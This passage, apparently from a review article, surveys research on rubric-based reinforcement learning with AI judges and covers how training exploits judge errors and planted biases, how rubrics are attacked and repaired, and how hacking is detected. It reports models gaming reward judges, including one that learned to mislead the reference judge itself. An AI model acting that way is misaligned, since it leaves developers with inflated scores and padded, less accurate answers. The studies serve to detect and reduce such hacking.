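This is explicit aggregation, with credit added for each fault the answer avoids. Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | True of the answer? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 4 | Yes | 4 |
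| Warns against ice and explains why | 3 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | No | 0 |
| Recommends butter or oil | −2 | No | 2 |

The answer warns against ice but gives no reason, so it fails the second criterion. It earns 6 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.6. If the judge mistakenly credits that criterion, the reward is (4 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.9.

Now suppose the model writes a second answer that is identical except that it gives the reason. Both judges correctly give it 0.9. The accurate judge ranks it above the first answer, so training pushes the model toward explaining. The mistaken judge scores the two answers equally, so training on its scores doesn't favor the answer that explains.

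None of the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training had a negative weight. Any that covered faults used positive criteria, such as one that gives credit when a response contains no incorrect medical statements.

### Errors that grew during training

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. Three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a panel that graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but the panel's scores never influenced training.

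Every 25 training steps, the researchers took 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k},$$

where the sums run over all the prompts, $N_k=1$ if the training judge has newly credited the criterion, and $J_k=1$ if all three reference judges reject it. For example, if the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the second, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. A criterion that two of the three reference judges reject doesn't count, which makes the measure conservative.

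The table shows the exploitation rates and how each judge's verdicts on the untrained model's answers compared with the panel's majority vote.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
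| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's scores kept climbing in both subjects, while the panel's scores rose much less and then leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score went from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training and was 0.36 near the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem, and their medical exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

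The exploitation rate could rise even if the model were not learning to exploit anything. Suppose random errors by the judge add 10 points of undeserved new credit at every check. If real improvements add 15 points, the rate is 40%. If real improvements then slow to 5 points, the rate rises to 67%, even though the judge is no easier to fool. But random errors should remove credit about as often as they add it, so they can't explain why the weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had stopped.

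HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics and a different AI judge, served as an outside check. When the medical model was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. When it was trained with the strong judge, its score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The training judge was again GPT-4o-mini, and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a hard set of medical prompts, the reference score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a reference judge that was just harsher would give lower scores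 throughout, but its scores wouldn't fall while the training judge's rose. Their reference judge costs 20 times as much per word as the training judge, which is why developers often train with the cheaper one.

In these experiments, errors grew as the model moved toward answers that the judge got wrong. Research on preregistration gives no reason to expect this, since patients don't respond to the choice of statistical test. A developer who tested the weak judge only once, before training, would have seen 83% agreement in medicine and might reasonably have thought that good enough.

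The results for the strong judge are harder to interpret because the panel also consists of AI models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 decisions in each field. On a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails, the panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100. The strong judge scored 80 in both fields, while the weak one scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure the panel was no better than the strong judge, so some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been correct.

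*Agreement Without Alignment* found that AI judges can come to agree more with one another without agreeing more with people, so agreement within the panel doesn't settle the question either.

### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs to find out what kinds of mistakes the training judges made. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described each mistake in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types.

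| Type of error | Share | What it could look like for the burn question |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer must warn against ice and explain why, but it only gives the warning |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | The answer must advise seeing a doctor about a large burn, but it only calls large burns serious |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | The answer must recommend 20 minutes of running water, but it only mentions cooling the burn |

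For most of the partly met criteria, the answer supplied only one of two required elements. That error made up a third of all cases. In another fifth, the judge checked only that the answer was on the right topic.

The judges often gave credit when part of a criterion was missing, even though they had been instructed to withhold it. Vagueness, which leaves researchers free to choose how to interpret a plan, therefore can't fully explain what they did. Splitting a compound criterion into two would prevent this particular mistake.

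The mix of errors hardly changed during training, and it was similar in medicine and science. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that AI judges in general have these weaknesses. That seems likely, although some of the similarity could come from how the errors were sorted, since the same two models described and classified all of them.

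Research on human evaluators gave reason to expect these mistakes, since the engineering professors who rated job candidates also scored unevenly within fixed categories. But the candidates, unlike a model in training, couldn't learn from the professors' habits and adjust.

### A signal for when to stop

If a training judge's score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving, developers need another way to decide when to stop training. Calculating the exploitation rate takes three expensive judges at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. It compares how the model writes with and without access to the rubric.

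The researchers first put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the same model would find those answers with and without the rubric in view. If $\ell$ is the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), the gap is

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})-\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt and rubric})\big].$$

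For example, if the answers average −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the model learns to write the same way without the rubric, the gap moves toward zero. When training starts teaching it habits that raise only the judge's score, the gap should stop shrinking.

The rubric-guided answers are a useful target because they score much higher on the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric. During training with the weak judge, the model never scored above about 0.38 without seeing the rubric.

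In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off will usually correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. Under the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. When the researchers repeated the medical experiment with three model sizes, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for two sizes and 75 steps apart for the largest.

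The practical benefit was modest. For those three models, stopping when the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while stopping when the training judge's score peaked gave one between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best.

Using this measure also means taking the rubric as the definition of a good answer. A model can move toward a rubric while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training in both subjects, but this doesn't by itself show that the answers improved overall.

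### Faults the rubric left out

That is what seems to have happened in medicine. On 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. When the three reference judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. When the same judges worked without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics were:

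| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers covered more, but they had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

The rubrics favored this kind of writing. An AI classifier sorted their 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. By weight, 90.2% rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of something bad, such as an error or an invented detail. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplied by the weights, the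 first change adds about 13.4 percentage points to the total score and the second subtracts less than 0.2.

The share of safety disclaimer criteria met rose the most, from 26% to 60%. Advice to consult a doctor is easy to add to almost any medical answer. The share met for specific factual statements, which made up about half of the total weight, rose only from 21% to 34%.

Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but listing every way an answer could be misleading, padded or beside the point is much harder. The economists' worry that detailed plans would discourage researchers from looking for anything outside them is a partial parallel in human research. The difference is that leaving a fault out of a training rubric can make the fault more common, whereas leaving a side effect out of a trial's plan doesn't make it more severe.

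Incentive economics comes closer to predicting this. In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that people who have several tasks shift their effort toward the ones that are easier to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI. They assume that an answer has several kinds of quality, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the model has limited effort to divide among them. Suppose quality $i$ is really worth $v_i$ and the evaluation pays $r_i$ for it. The model then behaves as if its value were

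$$\tilde v_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)v_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it}\\(1-\lambda)v_i & \text{if it doesn't,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the model's behavior, as opposed to what the developers really want.

In a simple example, completeness and accuracy are each worth 1, but the evaluation gives a weight of 1 to completeness and 0 to accuracy. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the model's weights are 1 for completeness and 0.1 for accuracy. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split under these weights is in proportion to their squares, or 100 to 1. With one unit of effort in total, the answer is then worth 1.09, which is 23% less than the 1.41 from an equal split.

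Wang and Huang prove that a model never puts more than the ideal effort into a quality the evaluation doesn't cover, and under mild further conditions always puts in less. They call reward hacking a structural result of any finite evaluation, which no single repair can remove. The theorem doesn't fully explain the medical results, because it compares a trained model with an ideal one and doesn't predict that accuracy will fall below where it started. Conciseness probably fell simply because adding material to an answer makes it longer, however much effort the model has.

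Mahmoud and colleagues are cautious about the cause because their analysis is correlational. They didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away, and they trained only one model in each condition. Answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect showed no such relationship, so the trained model may have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

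A larger problem is that the "rubric-free" judges had criteria too. They had instructions to rate the five specific qualities in the table before giving an overall score, to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they favor the original model's style. The comparison shows that two reasonable standards can produce sharply different ratings of the same answers. It doesn't show which standard patients or doctors would prefer, because no people rated these pairs.

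The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. On 33% of the prompts where both sets of judges reached a majority, judges using the rubric favored the trained model while judges without it favored the original, compared with 70% for the training rubrics. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02. One would expect this if unlisted faults caused the disagreement, but the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

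Using the strong judge instead of the weak one also reduced the drop in the overall rating without rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

Some rubrics fail because they include bad criteria. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write scoring rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. One criterion in the resulting rubric gave full credit for an answer of 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one scored 36.

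Across 150 such questions and 11 rubric-writing models, 8% to 26% of the rubrics scored an unsupported answer at least as high as the honest one. These rates depend heavily on the AI model that checks whether an answer is unsupported. On 45 of the hardest questions, Qin and colleagues changed only the checker's setup, keeping the rubrics, answers and scores the same, and the rate moved from 33% to 76%. Critics of preregistration have made the same point about faulty plans.

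### Biases planted in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of an answer or the full list of a judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias themselves. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second checked for a particular feature that has nothing to do with quality. The reward was

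$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was usually 0.5. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the model began to collect the bonus at the expense of the task.

Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one at a time, in training on instruction following and on health questions. Hacking began in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. To find the reason, they examined the first 60 steps, before any hacking had started. They calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds that the biased feature appears in successful and unsuccessful answers. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.11 and 0.20, and the ratio is about 0.54.

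| Training task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

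Within each task, the model found a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers from the start. There were only six runs, but the pattern also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

Self-praise took the longest to appear in both tasks but did the most harm. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Monitoring only the first 400 steps would not have revealed the problem.

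Because natural biases may be less regular than a fixed bonus, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that real judges already had, although they used some preliminary training to make the model produce the relevant patterns more often. They predicted that a model will first exploit the flaw with the highest "exposure", which is how often the model already produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers earns only about one, even if the judge wrongly accepts it 90% of the time.

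Exploitation occurred in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted that pattern in only six. All the exploitation happened on hard prompts, where the model seldom earned a reward legitimately. Developers who audit a judge before training therefore need to know what their model tends to write as well as what the judge gets wrong. Auditors of registered trials have no equivalent need, because they compare two finished documents.

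Once training is under way, it may be possible to detect hacking from the records without a reference judge. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate clean scores, and looks for changes over time. In the six runs with hacking, the better version of the agent identified when hacking began to within 16 steps in five cases and was 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed hacking in three of the six. Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

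### When the reference judge is deceived too

All of these comparisons depend on a score that the trained model hasn't learned to manipulate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the group that built DeepSeek-GRM) found a case where the reference judge failed as well. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

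The judges that scored immediately led to ordinary reward hacking, whatever their size. Most of the trained models reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while the reference judge's scores rose at first and then dropped. A larger judge only delayed the drop. Liu and colleagues also gave one of these judges a rubric for each prompt, written by the reference judge. This raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the hacking continued.

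During training against the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. One of the resulting models, which started as the small Llama-3.1-8B, got high scores by misleading the judges instead of doing the tasks. This also worked on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a different AI judge, where the model beat the baseline about 90% of the time, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn it about being misled this way, but it still gave high scores.

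This probably happened because the reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning and picked up its weaknesses, so a model that learned to fool them could also fool the reference judge. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, the reference judge's scores fell during training as before, which at least made the hacking visible.

A judge's agreement with the reference on a fixed set of answers did not predict any of this. One of the reasoning judges scored 89.3, almost the same as the rubric-guided judge that led to ordinary hacking (89.7).

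Mahmoud and colleagues' panel should be harder to deceive, because its members come from three companies and none of them helped to train the judges. It is uncertain how much protection this gives. The deception in Liu's experiment carried over from gpt-oss-120b to GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, but OpenAI made both models, so the result doesn't show whether another company's judge would have been fooled.

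Auditors of medical trials never faced authors who had practiced on a copy of the auditor, so they could assume that a closer look would reveal more. In Liu's experiment, a stronger judge and a separate benchmark both indicated success. The researchers discovered the deception by reading the answers themselves, and found it in all 100 they inspected.

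## Rubrics revised or varied during training

If a rubric stays the same throughout training, so do its gaps, and the model has thousands of chances to find them. Developers can look for the gaps before training, add criteria as the model changes, or vary which criteria they apply from one step to the next. Each approach restores some of the discretion that developers lose by precommitting.

### Graders who revise their criteria

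People may not know what they want from an answer until they have read a few. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool called EvalGen. The participants checked how well GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out and described well-known people and organizations in 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested pass-or-fail criteria, the participants edited them and graded some outputs, and EvalGen then selected the automatic checks that agreed best with their grades.

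As they graded, the participants reinterpreted their criteria and thought of new ones, and several went back to change earlier grades. Three of the nine reopened the tool to revise their criteria, and more than half said they would have liked to if they had had more time. One participant who graded some outputs before choosing criteria discovered rules that weren't in the original instructions. Another, who chose criteria without grading any outputs first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples beforehand.

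Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before judging outputs. That conclusion is too general for a study of nine people who worked for up to 40 minutes, mostly on a task someone else had chosen. They also didn't test whether the later criteria were better. Still, most teachers would recognize criteria drift from marking essays. It differs from principle drift if the grader goes back and applies the new criteria to every output, because then all the outputs are judged by the same standard.

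Later work has tried to use people's judgments to infer what they want, instead of asking them to state it in advance. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) infers the weights people give to a rubric's criteria. Suppose accuracy has a weight of $w$ and clarity a weight of $1-w$. Someone prefers an answer that is 2 points more accurate and 1 point less clear than another, so $2w-(1-w)>0$ and $w$ must be above 1/3. The same person rejects an answer that is 1 point more accurate and 2 points less clear, so $w$ must be below 2/3. More comparisons narrow the range, or show that no set of weights fits the person's choices. A test with 80 evaluators, using up to eight early comparisons from each, confirmed that the inferred weights still need a separate audit.

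### Testing the rubric before training

If reading answers improves the criteria, developers can do the reading before training starts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, first worked out which mistakes in a rubric do the most harm. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, that keeps the model close to its starting point $\pi_0$. The best model under a reward $r$ then gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability proportional to

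$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the weight. Suppose we rank the starting model's answers by true quality from 0 to 1 and set $\beta$ at 0.01. Zhang's formula then gives an average quality of 0.99 for a perfect reward and 0.91 for a reward that reverses the order of the best tenth of answers. Reversing the worst tenth instead has no noticeable effect on the average. The formula assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so it does not account for a judge's bias toward length or formatting.

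To make rubrics more accurate at the top, Zhang's team refined them as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The current rubric scores a pool of answers from other, stronger models.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and turns the differences between them into new or sharper criteria.
4. The new rubric scores the pool again, and the process repeats.

In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the rubric gained a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

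Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each kind of rubric and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. Refining the rubrics raised the trained model's win rate from 21.7% to 34.4% in health and from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4.1 rates highly. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351, which is better evidence of a real gain.

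In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. They were also still often inaccurate on pairs of strong answers, where the theory says accuracy matters most. On those pairs, they agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

Comparing good answers may not reveal what a bad answer can get away with. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, a different group from the one behind Rubric Dropout, have one AI agent attack the rubric and another repair it. Suppose the question is what the capital of France is, and the rubric only checks for "Paris". The loop runs like this:

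1. The attacker writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious fault, such as "Paris, a city in Asia".
2. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms that the fault is real and serious.
3. The repair agent revises the rubric.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria have survived.
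5. The loop stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

The table shows how often each kind of rubric gave the higher score to the better of two answers, averaged over nine test sets:

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Repaired after the attacker only described possible faults | 71.7% |
| Repaired using full-mark answers without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
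| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to imagine what might be wrong with its rubric therefore helped much less than making it produce a bad answer that passed the rubric. The rubrics also hardly grew, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark rising from 4.4 to 4.7.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 user queries, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For one model, *Chasing the Tail* scored slightly higher on the AlpacaEval benchmark (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor led 33.6% to 31.9% after a correction for length. This is indirect evidence that its rubrics encourage less padding. The experiment didn't track a reference judge's score during training, so it doesn't show whether quality eventually declined. If the quality judge wrongly identifies a fault, the repair agent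 will write that mistake into the rubric.

A flaw matters more in a rubric that covers many prompts, which is the kind that Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audit and repair. Their attacker made 500 attempts per criterion to get a high score while violating the criterion's intent. An attempt counted if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and a second model, which didn't see the score, confirmed the violation. For a repair, an AI assistant gets examples of correct and mistaken scores and proposes new wording, such as a cap on the score or a clause about what not to reward. The system accepts the new wording only if, on separate data,

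$$F(r')<F(r)\quad\text{and}\quad A(r')\ge A(r)-\delta,$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the old and new criteria, $F$ is the share of attacks that succeed, $A$ measures how well the scores of different judges agree, and $\delta$ is the loss of agreement the developers will tolerate. Otherwise the old wording stays.

With $\delta$ set at zero, the repairs reduced successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%. Without any limit on lost agreement, the rate fell to 29.9%. The repaired rubrics were no better at predicting which ordinary answers people preferred (64.9% against 65.0%). People who checked the violations the second model had confirmed agreed with only 72.7% of them. Roy and colleagues didn't train a model on the repaired rubrics, so nobody knows whether the improvement would last during training.

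A low rate of successful attacks can also mean that a response has to meet few requirements. In this audit, attacks succeeded least often against rubrics from another method, Auto-Rubric, but only about 3% of their criteria applied to a typical prompt.

### Adding criteria as the model changes

Some faults may not exist until training produces them. Self-praise is one example, in which a model learns to open with a line such as "The following advice is the most relevant". Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that nobody can foresee every such habit. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts from a fixed rubric and adds to it at each training step:

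1. The current model and a comparison model each write eight answers to a prompt. The comparison model is either the original model or the model from the previous step.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, looks at each pair of answers and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new ones.
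4. The judge scores the current model's answers on the original and new criteria together.
5. Training updates the model, and the next step starts again from the original rubric.

The argument for doing this has a mathematical form. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it. Training follows the gradient of the reward, the direction in which small changes to the model raise the score fastest. If $g_U$ is the gradient of the true reward and $g_R$ that of the rubric's reward, then

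$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le \sqrt{E\lVert\nabla\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probability of each answer and $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion reduces this upper limit on the error. But the result assumes that the additions belong to the true reward and have the right weights, and a mistaken criterion would add an error of its own.

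One of the paper's own examples shows how easily this could happen. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric only requires the answer to mention that limewater turns milky. Rezaei's team gives "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a good feature missing from the rubric. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so rewarding that sentence would teach the model something false.

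The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and measured how often its answers beat a baseline:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| The same, plus general requirements for all prompts | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
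| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The fixed rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but adjusting for length removes the whole gain. OnlineRubrics added up to 8.6 points to the raw win rate and 2.4 to 3.5 points to the length-adjusted one, so much of its advantage may also come from longer answers.

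Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wasn't used in training, also scored answers to new prompts using only the fixed rubrics. The better version of OnlineRubrics raised this score from 61.0 to 63.2 on general prompts and from 39.2 to 41.5 on science and mathematics. These gains are modest, but the added criteria couldn't have inflated them. Rezaei and colleagues don't report whether the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's grew more slowly with OnlineRubrics. That would have been a more direct test of reward hacking.

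The method also gives up much of its precommitment because it draws the added criteria from the same answers it then scores, much as OpenRS writes new criteria for each pair. It scores every answer in the group against the same list, but a model might learn to write answers that lead o3-mini to propose criteria those answers already meet. The experiments didn't test for this.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

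Rubric Dropout requires no new criteria. Yang and colleagues found that a reference judge's scores fell while the training judge's scores kept rising, and they suspected that a fixed rubric makes shortcuts too dependable. If every rubric rewards good organization at every training step, a model can earn that reward every time by opening each answer with a tidy summary.

At each training step, their method drops a random share $f$ of the criteria but always keeps at least three. With $m_k=1$ if criterion $k$ stays and 0 if it doesn't, weight $w_k$ and verdict $s_k$, the reward is

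$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

The method scores all the answers to a prompt on the same subset of criteria, then draws a new subset at the next step. The judge still grades the full list in one request, so the method adds almost no overhead.

Dropout should weaken advantages that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on one criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The broadly better answer therefore gets the steadier reward. Yang's team offers this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

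The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, both at their best and averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Subject and period | Fixed rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best | 31.2% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Medicine, late | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, best | 67.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Science, late | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Most of the benefit of dropping criteria appears late in training, after quality has started to fall. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the fixed rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak would be better than either, so dropout is most useful to a developer who doesn't know where the peak is. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none (27.7%), perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task. Giving more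 weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did even worse (27.0%), which suggests that concentrating the reward makes it easier to exploit.

Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs. The researchers repeated one dropout setting, a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria dropped. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the fixed rubric. The 3.1-point difference between the runs is larger than the bigger model's gain in medicine. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

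Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout. If three criteria measure the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A version called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops them together. It scored 0.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in medicine and 1.5 higher in science for the largest model. In the setting with repeated runs, it scored 2.8 points higher in one comparison and 1.1 lower in the other.

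### Repairs that move the problem

Repairing faults one at a time can create new ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a learned reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. They did four runs at each of three settings:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
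| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty worked as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

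Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence, since hedging takes up words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This is plausible, but shorter answers might also have reduced accuracy directly, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also used a learned reward model, not a rubric. A developer who added "stays under 200 words" to a medical rubric could have the same problem, because a model can save words by cutting warnings.

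They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the problem or overcorrected, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof describes four starting models with the same reward, repair and test data but different outcomes after training. The test gives the same result for all four because it doesn't use anything the trained models write. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

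Researchers can test a repaired reward by training one model with it and another with the old reward, then comparing the models' quality and any side effects. Lamparth's team surveyed 30 published repair methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out a new problem. The team recommends testing at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. By that standard, the evidence for RubricArmor is incomplete, and PReMISE has not yet been tested.

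### How complete a rubric can be

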